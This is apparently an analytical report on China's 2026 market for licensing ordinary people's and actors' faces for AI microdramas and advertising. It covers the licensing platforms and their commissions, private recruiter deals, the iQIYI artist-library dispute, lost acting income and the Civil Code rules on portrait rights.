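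Purchases from the joint catalogue go through a salesperson on WeChat and can't be completed on its website. Buyers scan a code to add the salesperson, say whose face they want, and describe the drama and the role. The salesperson gets the influencer's authorisation, and after payment the buyer receives selfies, costume and make-up pictures, and test shots in several styles. The licence covers one drama, in which the character can appear any number of times.

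The influencer also promotes the drama after its release at no extra charge. For 500 yuan, a producer could therefore get a face and also reach several hundred thousand followers, which a synthetic character doesn't have. The promotion may be a better reason to buy than the face itself, especially since so few new AI dramas find a large audience.

Someone who wants to sell a face through the joint catalogue has to contact the same WeChat account, because the website has no registration page for sellers. A representative told 新京报 that the service was still in a trial period and accepted people with no followers, but that getting work depended on what producers wanted. Sellers sign for at least a year. They can ask to leave earlier, but they can't stop a drama already in production.

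### Launch dates, catalogues and commissions

The Next Web, following Rest of World, says ActID started in March, while the Southern Metropolis Daily gives 20 May as the official launch. Both could be right if the website opened quietly in March and the company announced it in May, which would also explain why hardly anyone noticed it in the spring.

New Claw was founded in April, but its platform probably opened to buyers around the end of June, since 快科技 wrote on 28 August that it had been online for only two months. In October, New Claw still described the platform as in public testing.

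The platforms publish different kinds of totals, so their sizes are hard to compare. The dates below are when the press reported the figures.

| Platform | Number | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ActID | About 800 registered users, of whom about 300 had agreed to license their faces | July |
| Unnamed, probably New Claw | 279 faces | 7 September |
| New Claw | 347 listings | 15 September |
| Huimeng Xingxiang | 132 influencers | 15 September |
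| Mirafans | More than 10,000 registered users and 3,000 likenesses, by its own count | 12 October |

The unnamed catalogue in the Beijing Daily's test is probably New Claw's. Most of its faces cost 500 yuan, New Claw's minimum, and the most expensive cost 6,000, the highest list price that 新京报 found on New Claw. If the two catalogues are the same, New Claw added 68 faces in about a week. Its supply was then growing quickly, but more faces were also competing for each order.

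Mirafans has more likenesses than the other catalogues, at 3,000, but buyers may be able to license the faces of fewer than 3,000 people. The company could be counting several looks for one person, or faces that aren't yet available to license. At ActID, for example, fewer than half of registered users had agreed to license their faces. The rest may have joined for its other service, which ActID advertises as free insurance for a person's likeness.

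Reports about commission conflict because the platforms charge different rates. ActID was taking 10% in July. 王 reports a cut of about 30% without naming the platform, but the procedure described, including the 24-hour confirmation, matches New Claw's. A 30% commission also fits the bank employee's reported income of nearly 2,500 yuan, since seven licences at 500 yuan come to 3,500 yuan, or 2,450 after commission. Some articles put the employee's earnings at 3,500 yuan, which is probably the amount before commission.

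The joint catalogue keeps far more. Its representative told 新京报 that ordinary people usually sign a non-exclusive contract, under which the platform keeps 60% and the seller gets 40%. On a 500-yuan sale, the seller would receive 450 yuan from ActID, about 350 from New Claw and 200 from the joint catalogue. Exclusive contracts have a different split, which the representative didn't specify.

New Claw may not be profitable despite its higher rate. It arranged nearly 70 deals worth about 40,000 yuan in its first two months, according to 快科技. A 30% share of that is about 12,000 yuan, and New Claw has to photograph every seller, including those whose faces don't sell.

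### Looking for the finished dramas

All three platforms told 新京报 about completed deals or projects in progress, and some gave transaction figures. Because so little of the resulting work was public, the reporters couldn't tell whether producers had finished the projects without publicising the licensed faces or had never really started them.

Some of this work would be hard to find even if it existed, because advertisements don't normally credit their models and a drama company has little reason to disclose that it paid 500 yuan for a minor character's face. Some projects also take longer than the speed of AI production would suggest. Yan Ziqi joined Mirafans in July and got a job in early September, but the project was still under way on 9 October.

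Even so, the shortage of examples counts against the platforms. Many AI dramas take only days to make, so a face licensed in July could easily have been on screen by mid-September. New Claw also advertises that it monitors the internet around the clock for its sellers' faces. If the monitoring works, the company should be able to find the dramas and advertisements that used those faces legally, and a few examples would be useful publicity.

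The reporters also found obvious signs of AI generation in the pictures of several "real actors" in the joint catalogue. Many entries linked to a Douyin or Xiaohongshu account where a buyer could check the person's identity, but the entries for some people with few followers had no link. A short-drama producer told 新京报 that it was hard to know whether such an actor existed or whether someone had taken another person's photographs.

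The platform said it had used AI to make the display pictures match. It also said it had signed agreements with the people themselves and held their identity details and signing records. Those records could settle the question, but a buyer browsing the catalogue can't see them. A cautious producer could ask for a short video call with the actor before paying.

Seedance's liveness check wouldn't reliably expose a fake seller either, because AI-generated portraits are exempt from it. A producer could therefore pay for a real face, receive a synthetic one and use it without trouble.

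## Deals made directly with actors, students and older people

A producer can also license a face without using a platform. Directors, casting agents and people who recruit for part-time jobs arrange these deals privately. They may still handle most of the trade, though nobody counts private deals. Tang (2026) reports in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* that 10,000 yuan buys 50 faces at once for a single drama. By comparison, New Claw took two months to arrange nearly 70 sales.

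### How recruiters find people

An actress interviewed for 钛媒体's *300 元卖掉你的脸，下一秒就成为 AI 短剧主角* said some of the first recruiters were casting directors, who already knew plenty of actors short of work. Others came from elsewhere in the microdrama business. The Paper's *短剧演员，开始“卖脸”* (2026) describes a man called Liubai, who once worked for a leading microdrama rights company. In March he saw a production company's request for faces in a group chat and began finding them himself. His main client is a large listed producer.

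People who answer Liubai's posts send him a three-view sheet, which he passes to the client. If the client wants the face, he asks for a photograph of the person holding their identity card and then sends a contract. He prefers microdrama actors because they understand the business and don't cost much. After three months he had signed only a few people, since many of those who contacted him were just exploring the idea. His client has used the faces in AI dramas, but Liubai doesn't know which ones.

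The advertisements in casting groups are short. One offered sweet-looking women 150 yuan for a half-hour shoot and a one-year licence. Another promised the leads in AI comic dramas an average of 500 to 2,000 yuan a day. The familiar 100-yuan offer sometimes limited how the producer could use the photographs. An actress showed 潮新闻 a screenshot of one such offer, under which the producer would use the two or three photographs only in a named drama and the performer could still take other jobs.

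Xiong Shihao, an agent for actors and models, told The Paper that the contracts for such offers tend to be vague. He said many companies promise to tell people how their faces are used, but the contracts don't require it. Xiong co-founded a licensing platform in May, so he has a reason to make private deals sound risky. Still, Liubai's experience supports him, because sellers have little chance of finding out where their faces were used if the buyer can't tell them.

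### From one drama to a lifetime

Private deals differ mainly in how long they last and whether the seller can license the same face to anyone else.

| Form of deal | Terms offered or reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One drama | 100 yuan in a casting group | 潮新闻 |
| One drama, priced by budget | 400 yuan for an ordinary production, 1,500 for a top-grade one | The Paper |
| One year | 150 yuan in an advertisement, 2,000 from one company | The Paper |
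| Three years | 300 yuan | 钛媒体 |
| Exclusive | 20,000 yuan a year for an established actor, 1,000 to 5,000 for an ordinary person | The Paper |
| Lifetime buyout | 500 to 1,500 yuan | 潮新闻 |
| Annual fee and a share | 1,000 yuan a year, plus a share each time a client uses the face | 钛媒体 |
| Part of a company contract | Up to ten years, with basic pay and commission | 潮新闻 |

The length of a licence has little effect on its price. At the bottom of the range, a lifetime buyout costs 500 yuan, the same as some actresses were offered for a single year. That may explain why, as an actress told 潮新闻, few people choose buyouts and more prefer a share of the income from each drama. A lifetime deal may not be worth much to the buyer either, because it is doubtful that Chinese law would enforce all of it.

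Recruiters present revenue sharing as the fairer arrangement. One social-media post asked for ordinary people to license their faces for a long-term share, and stressed that this wasn't a one-off sale. But the seller has to trust the company's count of how often it used the face, whereas someone paid a flat fee, even a poor one of 100 yuan, knows whether the money has arrived. Haibao News, whose May investigation 愛傳媒 summarised, found recruiters offering "AI digital artists" several years of guaranteed income and a share of drama revenue. It warned that companies might not honour these promises.

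Some actors license their faces as part of an ordinary job. Directors told 潮新闻 that many companies make performers sign a likeness agreement along with their main contract. The director Chen Shi said some of these agreements last ten years. Others cover a particular project and pay a few hundred to about 1,000 yuan per drama. A new actor who is pleased to have a contract at all may not read the likeness clause closely. One foreign microdrama actor adds clauses to his acting contracts that forbid the use of his likeness in AI.

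### Grades, students and older people

Haibao News found that some recruiters grade faces by appearance, from A+ to C, and set prices accordingly. This grading makes more sense for leads, who still have to be attractive, than for other roles, where an ordinary face is often more useful.

An employee of an AI drama company in Hangzhou told 潮新闻 that the firm had been buying ordinary people's likenesses in large numbers since March or April. Many of the sellers were students and "community aunties" (middle-aged and older women from the neighbourhood). Extras and moderately successful actors signed too. Contracts usually ran for at least a year and sometimes for two or three. The employee described the deal as a way to sell your face once and then earn money without further work, though the licence may pay only once.

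Recruiters have to look harder for older people, who are less likely to be in actors' chat groups. Liubai told The Paper that, as far as he knew, some small companies had handed out eggs at the entrance to a village, brought people over in batches to sign and be photographed, and paid each of them a few hundred yuan. He was describing other companies' methods, so this is hearsay. If it's true, the companies probably didn't explain the terms properly to everyone who signed.

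Producers need older faces for grandparents and mothers-in-law, and for dramas with older heroines, such as *Twilight in Later Years*. These dramas are presumably meant for viewers of about the same age, who might quickly tire of heroines who look alike. Advertisers can want younger faces. One recruiter in the 钛媒体 article, who was looking for faces for online shopping, would take only women aged 30 or under.

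### Deciding whether to sell

Dai Zongqi is a 33-year-old actress under contract to a major production company in Hengdian. In 2026 she stopped getting microdrama work, and a casting director offered her 500 yuan to use her face in AI dramas for a year. "So my face is worth just 500 yuan a year?" she wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu. She calculated that this was 42 yuan a month and asked her followers whether she should sell.

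Besides the price, Dai objected to how a director had offered her a licence. She told Tang that he gave her a standard agreement and refused to go through the terms. She would have had to trust him not to misuse her face, and it would have been up to her to discover any misuse. Tang doesn't report that she signed. By September Dai was thinking of leaving the industry.

Lin Min, a pseudonym, received the same offer from a director she knew. He told her he was making AI dramas, badly needed characters and would pay 500 yuan for a year. She had no acting work but refused because she was afraid of coming across a drama and not recognising herself, she told 潮新闻. Dai had raised the same worry in her post. The two accounts are so alike that they may not be independent evidence. However, some actors were already saying in April that their portraits could be bought for 500 yuan, according to City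 News Service's *Actors Body Hits Out At Rampant AI Cloning of Voice, Image*.

Huangfu Moxi, a 30-year-old actress, refused to license her face after looking into the terms. The contracts she saw from some companies named the dates, the drama and the role, but she could read only a synopsis, not the full script. She worried that a producer would make her a villain and spoil her image. She told The Paper that she would license her face if the price were reasonable and the contract spelled everything out, but only one step at a time, not for several years at once.

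Li Yi, a 29-year-old mother in a small town in Hebei province, found it easy to decide to license her face. She earns extra money by posting product reviews for merchants, but that work had become scarcer as brands turned to AI, and the remaining jobs paid less than 100 yuan. A recruiter in one of her part-time job groups offered 300 yuan for a year's licence to use her face for digital salespeople. She had to take a few photographs and one or two short videos on her phone, record a set text and sign a contract.

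The whole job took less than 30 minutes, and Li told 钛媒体 that she thought it was good value. She didn't worry about leaks or misuse, because she had been sending merchants pictures of herself for years and couldn't control those either. That reasoning is sensible only for the photographs, because she also supplied her voice and written permission, which a merchant with an old review photograph wouldn't have. Li was comparing the 300 yuan with the price of a product review and, unlike an actress in the drama trade, didn't have to consider whether she would lose future roles to a cheap digital double.

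Chu Ting, the head of Mirafans, watched a 15-second sample that used her own face. The woman on the screen seemed strange to her, a confident professional who looked more like the person Chu imagined becoming than like Chu herself. She compared the double to a character in the television series *The Queen of News* and thought that actors and ordinary people might enjoy having a second self. Her enthusiasm isn't typical of people who sell their faces, since she makes her living from licences and could presumably have the video deleted if she disliked it.

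Chu has found other people harder to persuade. She told 钛媒体 that about 70% of the influencers she approached didn't sign straight away, and that they mostly asked what their fans would think. Some models consider signing with an AI company a betrayal. But one performer she represents offered her likeness for free because she liked the script and the company expected the drama to reach 40 million views. That deal fell through when the producer proved disappointing.

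People in the business also disagree about when to sell. A Shanghai casting agent surnamed Liu told Tang that established actors should be careful but unknown ones should sell now, before the market has enough faces and prices drop. Xing Tang, a newcomer who works as an extra in Hengdian, was tempted but feared she would have no bargaining power once producers had got her face cheaply. A producer called Pipi, who uses licensed faces herself, told The Paper that she opposes buyouts because nobody knows what AI will be able to do later. An unknown actor could follow both Liu's and Pipi's advice by licensing a face for one drama, without exclusivity. Someone who signs a buyout gets the early money but can't benefit if Liu is wrong and prices rise.

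### iQIYI's artist library

The Hangzhou employee told 潮新闻 in June that big stars would never sign likeness deals. The streaming company iQIYI had already tried to show that they would, with poor results. On 20 April 2026 it presented Nadou Pro, an AI tool for filmmakers that includes an "AI artist library". Chief executive Gong Yu said more than 100 performers had agreed to join, according to *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate* (Jiang, 2026).

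The actor Zhang Ruoyun's studio soon said it had never signed any AI-related authorisation and was taking legal action. TechNode's *iQIYI's AI Artist Library faces growing storm as actors deny authorization* (2026) reports similar denials from representatives of Yu Hewei, Wang Churan and Li Yitong. Gong had also suggested that films made entirely by people might become "intangible cultural heritage", a phrase usually used for old crafts worth preserving. AFP's *Outrage in China after streaming site debuts AI actor 'database'* (2026) reports that "iQIYI went nuts" was the most discussed topic on the social network Weibo by midday.

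iQIYI replied that the performers had joined a contact list and hadn't licensed anything. "We are not currently licensing the likeness of actors," senior vice president Liu Wenfeng told AFP. He said the actor would have to confirm everything, down to the shot. The company clarified the next day that a producer would need to negotiate each project separately and sign an agreement before using anyone's image or voice, according to Yicai Global's *iQiyi Overhauls Content Strategy With AI-Driven Creator Ecosystem*.

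An actor could be on such a list and still truthfully deny having signed an AI authorisation. But that doesn't explain the case of Zhang and Yu, because Gong said that afternoon that they weren't on the list, GMT8 Press (2026) reported. He said their names had come from some media outlets. Early the next morning, several outlets corrected their stories about Yu, Zhang and Wang, according to GMT8 Press' *iQIYI* (2026), and iQIYI insisted that it had listed nobody without consent.

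The confusion may have started at iQIYI's launch rather than in the press. According to 新浪网's *爱奇艺官宣100多名艺人签约AI艺人库* (2026), video from the event shows the presenter mentioning Yu, Zhang and Wang along with performers such as Ma Su and Chen Zheyuan. The article appeared three months later, so it isn't strong evidence. Ma and Chen did join the library, which had 118 members by 20 August, 钛媒体 reported. The original "more than 100" is most safely read as a count of performers willing to hear proposals.

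At least some of them later went further and licensed digital doubles to perform in *不羡鸳鸯只羡仙*, a web drama made entirely with AI that iQIYI announced on 22 September. The actors never had to come to a set. Each licence covers one project and one role, according to 新浪乐迷公社's *《不羡鸳鸯只羡仙》主演为何授权AI数字分身？* (2026). The same article calls the drama the first all-AI web drama in China licensed by its own actors. That is true only if microdramas don't count, because the actress Qi Wei's authorised double had starred in one the month before.

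### Stars who have confirmed a licence

The best-documented celebrity deal is that of Joey Wong, who became famous in the 1987 film *A Chinese Ghost Story* and retired in 2004. In July 2026 her younger self appeared in an AI-generated advertisement for *Tianxia*, a game from the Chinese company NetEase. Wong spoke about the licence in August at an event for the game's players and said she liked trying new things. According to Tang, the agreement covers her likeness from her 20s and 30s, for limited uses and a fixed term.

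The Hong Kong actor Lawrence Ng, 62, has also confirmed that he licensed his younger likeness for an AI production. The Standard reported that he was pleased with the result and thinks AI performances can exist alongside live acting. Qi Wei launched an official digital double on 6 August, and it played the lead in the AI microdrama *末日盛夏*. Tang Guoqiang's double has appeared in a classroom as the ancient strategist Zhuge Liang, which shows that he approves of the double but not that anyone bought a licence.

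The million-yuan fees are much less certain. Neither side disclosed what Wong received. Media reports later put her three-year deal at seven figures, which could mean anything from one million to almost ten million, and Tang repeats the claim without naming anyone who could confirm it. It remains a rumour, though a plausible one for a star whose younger face many Chinese viewers still recognise.

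Even so, news of the celebrity deals affected people who could never ask for such terms. Song Si, a 26-year-old microdrama actress, had once refused 1,000 yuan a year plus a share of later income for the use of her face, because AI characters still looked artificial and she expected live acting to recover. Live acting didn't recover, and she joined an influencer agency to sell products in livestreams. In 2026 the agency also offered to license her face. Staff told her that a double would be like having another person working for her, that she would receive a fee for every episode, and that the company would act if anyone stole her face.

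Song had heard of actors whose faces turned up in dramas after an ordinary photo shoot, and she knew how hard it was for them to get redress. Then she read that Ng, Wong and Qi had licensed their likenesses. She told 钛媒体 that she decided one person couldn't resist the trend and signed for a year, partly because she hoped viewers would like her face and she would become known. For that to happen, viewers would have to find out whose face it was, but Pipi told The Paper that a production using only someone's likeness may leave that person's name out of the credits. Pipi considered this an advantage because a scandal involving the person would then be less likely to hurt the drama.

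## What a face sells for and what its owner earns

An ordinary person's face usually sells for a few hundred yuan, but most people who list theirs on a platform haven't sold it. Advertised prices are easy to misread because a fee may cover one episode, a whole drama or a year of use.

### Where the $15 and the $700 come from

The range of $15 to $700, which spread outside China in July, mixes several kinds of fee. The lower figure matches ActID's cheapest rate at the time, 99 yuan an episode. The Next Web doesn't say what $700 buys, which is about 4,700 yuan at the exchange rate it used for other prices. Tang puts the usual fee for a minor actor or influencer at 3,000 to 5,000 yuan per project, so the $700 probably covers a whole drama or advertisement. Tech Brew says only that producers sometimes pay per use.

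Other reports use different units. CCTV's finance channel put the price of an ordinary person's face at about 100 yuan per "short video", according to 新浪财经's *AI短剧带火人脸授权，普通人卖脸一次100元* (2026). The term could mean a short advertisement or a complete drama. 中国经营报's *素人AI卖脸一年200元* (2026) gives a price of 200 yuan a year in its headline. The business newspaper National Business Daily, in *AI时代，真人脸更值钱了！* (2026), found bundles of up to 50 ordinary people's faces selling for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for use in a single drama.

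| What the fee covers | Price per face, in yuan |
|---|---|
| One episode, on ActID in July | 99 to 500 |
| One short video | About 100 |
| One project, unknown face | 500 to 1,500 |
| One project, minor actor or influencer | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| One drama, in a bundle of 50 faces | 200 to 400 |
| One year, ordinary person | 200 |

Reports sometimes confuse the unit a price applies to, as with New Claw's 500-yuan minimum. The Next Web reports it as a minimum per image, while National Business Daily reports it as a minimum per title. The per-title version fits better because New Claw sells licences by project. The Next Web's "image" may be a translation of a Chinese word for a person's likeness.

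A lead in a 100-episode series would earn 50,000 yuan before commission if paid 500 yuan an episode, but only 500 yuan if that fee covered the whole drama. Staff at the agency that signed the actress Song Si told her that 100 episodes would mean 100 payments, according to *300 元卖掉你的脸，下一秒就成为 AI 短剧主角*, an article by the Chinese outlet 显微故事.

Such totals seem to be rare, since ActID's completed deals have ranged from 50 to 4,000 yuan. Even at the lowest July rate, 100 episodes would cost 9,900 yuan. If the 4,000 yuan was for a whole job, the buyer either used the face in fewer than 100 episodes or negotiated a discount.

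### Asking prices and completed sales

Sellers can ask for much more than buyers pay. On the three platforms that 新京报 tried in September, prices ranged from 50 to 10,000 yuan, apart from the unexplained listings at 99,999 yuan. The 50-yuan face was on ActID. Prices in the joint catalogue of Mirafans and Huimeng Workshop ranged from 100 to 5,000 yuan.

Most people ask little for their faces. In a catalogue of 279 faces, probably New Claw's, the Beijing Daily found 231 priced at 500 yuan. The most expensive, at 6,000 yuan, belonged to an elderly man. ActID's Liu Xiao told the newspaper that the market has no pricing standard and that fees range from a few hundred yuan to tens of thousands. Some platforms make sellers promise not to offer a lower price elsewhere.

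Faces on New Claw also sold for close to the minimum price, which was 500 yuan. The first 70 or so orders brought in about 40,000 yuan, an average of roughly 570 yuan each. After New Claw's 30% commission, the seller received about 400 yuan from an average order.

### How many people get an order

In July, two productions had licensed about ten faces through ActID. By late October, the platform had licensed more than 100 and had about 3,300 verified users, but its monthly turnover was at most 20,000 yuan. Divided equally, that comes to about 6 yuan per verified user per month, or less than one US dollar, before commission.

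A few people get a few hundred or a few thousand yuan and the rest get nothing, so nobody receives the 6 yuan average. That average also includes people who joined mainly to protect their faces. The tenfold growth in licensed faces hasn't clearly improved a seller's chances. The 100 licensed faces are about 3% of verified users, and in July the ten licensed faces were about 3% of the 300 people who had agreed to license theirs. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because some verified users may not have offered their faces for sale.

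The platform itself can't be earning much either. If ActID still takes 10%, its commission is no more than 2,000 yuan a month.

New Claw had about the same turnover in the summer, roughly 20,000 yuan a month from 30 to 40 orders, but far fewer sellers. Just over 200 people were listed in late August, and another 400 to 500 were waiting. Sharing the sellers' 70% equally among 200 people would give each of them 70 yuan a month. New Claw's sellers therefore earned more on average than ActID's, though most of the people listed on New Claw can't have made a sale.

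The bank employee whose face sold seven times in three days accounted for about a tenth of all New Claw's orders. Yu Zilin, the platform's founder, told National Business Daily that a friend had recommended the employee for his good looks. Viral accounts put the employee's income at either 2,500 or 3,500 yuan, and the difference is probably just the commission. Liu Xiao, who runs a competing platform, told the Beijing Daily that he didn't know where the 3,500-yuan story came from and that it might not be true. Both men have an interest in the story, and neither the buyer nor the employee has publicly confirmed it.

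It is misleading to suggest that an ordinary seller could expect seven sales at New Claw's minimum price, although that many are possible. The Southern Metropolis Daily reported that many members of the platforms' user groups complained of receiving no orders since uploading their faces. Staff on one platform replied that the company would try to put them in touch with more producers. Liu told the newspaper that producers didn't need many faces and that ActID couldn't guarantee everyone work.

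Wang Jinlin, a model in the southern city of Guilin, listed her face on ActID in May. She told Sixth Tone that a commercial buyer would typically offer a single payment of 500 to 1,000 yuan. By mid-October, no studio had asked to use her face, but she wasn't especially disappointed. She sees ActID partly as a way to protect her portrait, because she expects it to flag unauthorised uses.

### Why drama producers buy so few faces

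Low budgets are the most obvious reason. Tang says a 60-episode drama costs 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with live actors and as little as 200,000 with AI. Caixin's figures, given earlier, are lower for both, and the cheapest AI series cost under 20,000 yuan. A dozen supporting faces at 500 yuan each would add 6,000 yuan, which is only 3% of Tang's 200,000-yuan AI budget but almost a third of the budget for the cheapest series.

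Hongguo's payments also limit what producers can spend. Under its "A Thousand Micro-Dramas Plan", the app guarantees around 100,000 yuan for an AI project and 300,000 for one with real actors, according to Tang. A company that spends more than the guarantee must recover the difference from viewers or advertisers, and very few of the thousands of new dramas become hits.

Inventing a face is also cheap, though estimates differ. Mr Zheng, the head of AI production whom 王 interviewed, said his company could make one for 10 yuan. His team could even start from their own faces and change the features they didn't want. Someone at an AI comic-drama company told 显微故事 that a face made from scratch costs from several hundred yuan to more than 1,000, including dozens of pictures from different angles, modelling and repeated corrections.

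Both figures may be right, since Zheng seems to be counting only the face, while the other estimate covers a character ready for production. A 500-yuan licence is expensive compared with 10 yuan, but it could save money for a studio that would otherwise spend 1,000. The saving would be less than 500 yuan, though, because a licensed face also needs costumes, expressions and corrections before it can play a character. The producer Sanxing told Li that it could get distinctive faces by writing careful prompts, generating many versions and adding imperfections.

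Invented characters can also become popular. The lead character of *The Girl Who Was Laid Off*, a hit AI drama in summer 2026, became a Douyin influencer with more than 500,000 followers. Yang, an actress turned producer, told Tang that the character's unusually realistic face had helped, but that other AI dramas of similar quality hadn't attracted the same attention. A producer hoping to repeat that success would have little reason to license a stranger's face, especially since the studio can reuse its own character in sequels without paying anyone.

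Producers who want a real face can also take one without asking. Liu told the Southern Metropolis Daily that many people use a face they find online and deal with any questions later. The risk is small enough for some of them to accept. In one well-known case in the spring, Hongguo removed the drama and barred its producer from uploading new series for 15 days, according to Tang. Zheng described taking only a person's nose or face shape and blending it into another character, which makes the source much harder to prove.

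When producers pay for a face, they often want one that viewers already know. Zheng said demand was concentrated on celebrities and short-drama influencers, and that ordinary people had little chance. Yu disagreed, calling ordinary faces the "biggest gold mine" of the future because audiences are getting tired of standard AI looks. Ordinary people currently make up about 20% of New Claw's sellers, and actors and streamers the other 80%. Those are shares of the people listed rather than of sales, so they don't show whether Zheng or Yu is right.

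### Why advertisers became the main customers

Advertisers have become the main customers for licensed faces, though dramas created the trade. They need large numbers of short videos in which someone recommends a product, and hiring people to make them is expensive. An employee of an influencer agency told 显微故事 that someone with a million followers charges tens or even hundreds of thousands of yuan for one sales video. An ordinary person charges a few hundred, while somewhat more professional performers charge about 100 yuan a second.

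To make a video with AI, the agency uploads pictures of a person's face from the front, left and right, adds pictures of the product and writes a prompt. The video takes ten minutes to make and costs less than 10 yuan, the employee said. Seedance 2.0 costs $0.30 a second, according to deeplearning.ai. At that price, 10 yuan would buy only about five seconds of video, so the agency probably uses a cheaper tool or gets a discount.

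Even if the true cost is several times higher, the agency saves a lot. A campaign may need dozens or hundreds of videos. Hiring ordinary people to make 100 videos at 200 yuan each would cost 20,000 yuan, while making 100 with AI at 10 yuan each would cost 1,500, including 500 for a face. The agency can also test several versions quickly and revise videos that don't sell or that a client rejects, without filming them again.

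The employee said videos with a human face attract more viewers and buyers than those without one, and that AI versions sell as well as filmed ones. An agency that sells AI videos benefits from saying so, and its results may not apply to every product. But at these prices, a brand can profit even if its AI salesperson is much less persuasive than a famous influencer.

Brands use real faces mostly out of legal caution, though an invented face could recommend the same product. A brand puts its own name on the advertisement, so a complaint about a stolen face can damage its reputation as well as get the video removed. In October, scandals over a digital salesperson called Xiaohai and celebrities' stolen faces led some brands to make permission a condition of working with them, according to 显微故事. A signed licence also helps an agency get a video through a platform's compliance checks.

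Buying a face is most worthwhile for an advertiser who can reuse it freely. The agency employee described buying ordinary people's faces for 200 to 1,000 yuan and using them repeatedly for a year, which makes the cost per video almost nothing. New Claw's advertising licence lasts two years but covers only one project, so an agency with ten clients would have to pay ten times. That's better for the seller, but it gives the agency a reason to use a recruiter like the one who paid Li Yi 300 yuan for a year. Growing demand from advertisers may therefore not benefit the platforms much.

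Advertisers also pay more for someone who looks like a celebrity, the employee said. Staff at one platform told the Beijing Daily that they preferred people with striking features and weren't particularly looking for celebrity lookalikes. Their preferences may differ because an advertiser has a few seconds to catch someone's attention, while a drama needs characters viewers can tell apart.

### A licence fee compared with acting pay

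The gap is largest for successful actors. Guo Chao, a short-drama actor, told the Beijing Daily that a lead could license his face for 2,000 to 3,000 yuan a drama but earn 3,000 to 5,000 an hour, or even 10,000, for acting in person. Guo has received recruitment notices in agents' chat groups since March but hasn't accepted any. He wants to leave a record of some live performances. He said hardly any actors he knows have sold their faces.

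Dai Zongqi told Tang that even before AI arrived, few microdrama actors earned 40,000 to 50,000 yuan a day, and most got the bare minimum. On the Hongguo projects at Yang's company, the combined budget for leads, supporting actors and extras is 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. At Guo's usual rates, that would pay for one lead for about two to seven hours.

The same 10,000 yuan would buy 50 licensed faces for an AI drama. Replacing such a poorly paid cast may save the producer very little, so most of the savings have to come from doing without the crew, locations and days of filming. An actor can't keep live production going by accepting a lower fee if the fee was already only a few per cent of the budget.

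For lesser-known performers, a licence can pay well for the time it takes. A photo session lasts about an hour, and a 500-yuan sale on New Claw leaves the seller with 350. Cheng Qiao, the Hengdian performer, was earning 800 to 1,500 yuan for a full day in 2025. But the platforms have far too few buyers for a performer to sell a licence every day.

### How much live-action work has disappeared

There seems to be no count of lost acting jobs, only less direct evidence. The Standard, citing the Hong Kong magazine East Week, reported that AI had hurt more than two million people who depend on microdramas for a living. That figure covers everyone exposed to the change, including crews, and many of them may still have some work.

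The photographer Fan Xiang had only one job in March, and his income fell below 5,000 yuan. He had also waited more than six months to be paid for a finished drama, so AI wasn't his only problem. Yang went months without a speaking role before moving into production. She described crews in which a former camera assistant becomes the main operator and a complete beginner takes the assistant's place. Experienced people can lose work this way even when a live-action drama goes ahead.

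AI productions made up 38% of a top-100 drama viewing chart in January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to The Standard. The number of places left for other productions fell by a third, from 93 to 62, before Seedance 2.0 came out. Douyin then added about 50,000 new AI titles in March alone, Futurism reported, citing The New York Times.

It's less clear whether the number of live-action dramas has fallen. National Business Daily counts 122,000 AI titles among the 128,000 released in the first quarter, which leaves about 6,000 others, or 24,000 a year at that pace. There were 33,000 microdramas of all kinds in 2025. But the regulator's figures for January to August allow for up to 43,000 titles without AI, which would be an increase. The definitions differ too much to tell which is right. Whatever the number, a live drama made with a smaller cast in fewer days provides less work.

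People in different jobs describe the same fall in work from early 2026, and producers point to their budgets to explain it. This is the best evidence available, and it supports a serious loss of work, especially for lesser-known actors, but not a precise percentage. The Standard also reports the actress Hao Lei's warning that AI could replace 90% of actors, which is a prediction about the long run.

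### Whether licensing can replace that income

The platforms present themselves as a source of income for people who have lost work to AI. According to The Next Web, New Claw's operations lead, Long Lyu, told Rest of World that drama production and advertising budgets had shrunk, and that selling the rights to a photograph at least gave people a way to earn. Yu makes a similar argument about actors. Both men lost much of their earlier business to AI, and they are right that a licence pays people who would earn nothing from an unauthorised copy.

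But these amounts are far too small to replace a wage. An actor who used to work ten days a month at 800 yuan a day earned 8,000 yuan. At New Claw's minimum price, the actor would need to sell 23 licences a month to earn that much after commission. In its first two months, the platform arranged 30 to 40 licences a month for all its sellers combined. Its monthly turnover was about the same as the largest cast budget for one of Yang's live-action dramas, and so was ActID's turnover in October.

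Yu expects the market to grow. He calculates that if every AI drama budgeted for face licences, dramas alone could create a market of 100 million yuan or more. His estimate is reasonable, since about 387,000 AI dramas came out in the first eight months of 2026, and one 500-yuan licence for each would have cost producers more than 190 million yuan.

If the two million people in The Standard's report split that money equally after a 30% commission, each would still get less than 70 yuan for the eight months. If every drama licensed a dozen faces instead of one, each person would get about 100 yuan a month.

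## What the licence lets a producer do

For a few hundred yuan, a producer may get the right to use a face in one role in one drama or for nearly any purpose, depending mainly on the contract. The Civil Code limits what a contract can take from the seller, and these limits protect sellers more than most warnings about the trade suggest. But to benefit, sellers have to know the limits exist and be willing to argue over a 500-yuan job.

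### The portrait right

The rules are in Articles 1018 to 1023 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since January 2021. Article 1018 gives people the right to make, use and publish their own portrait, or to license others to do so. It defines a portrait as an external image, in any medium, by which a specific person can be identified. The definition isn't limited to photographs or faces, so an AI-generated character is a portrait if people can recognise a real person in it.

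Article 1019 forbids infringing portrait rights by vilifying or defacing a portrait, or by forging one with information technology. It also requires consent to make, use or publish a portrait, so a producer can break the law by generating someone's double without permission, even if nobody sees the drama.

Under the same article, a copyright holder also needs the consent of the person shown before publishing, copying or distributing a picture. So neither a studio that owns its character designs nor a platform that photographed the seller itself can use a recognisable double without that person's consent.

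Article 1020 lists uses that need no consent, such as private study, unavoidable use in news reporting and the official work of state bodies. None of them covers a commercial drama or an advertisement. Article 1023 extends the portrait rules to voices as far as they can apply.

Under Articles 992 and 993, people can license their portrait but can't waive or transfer their right to it. The lawyer Xiao Sa made the same point about face contracts in the Beijing Evening News' *AI短剧“千人一面”为哪般* (2026). A contract that a recruiter calls a "buyout" is therefore still a licence.

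### Unclear terms and very broad ones

If the two sides disagree about what a licence allows, Article 1021 requires an interpretation in favour of the person in the portrait. Suppose a contract permits use "in short dramas and related promotion", and the producer puts the face in a shampoo advertisement that runs between episodes. The producer could argue that the advertisement is related promotion, and the seller could argue that the phrase covers only promotion of the drama. A court should prefer the seller's reading.

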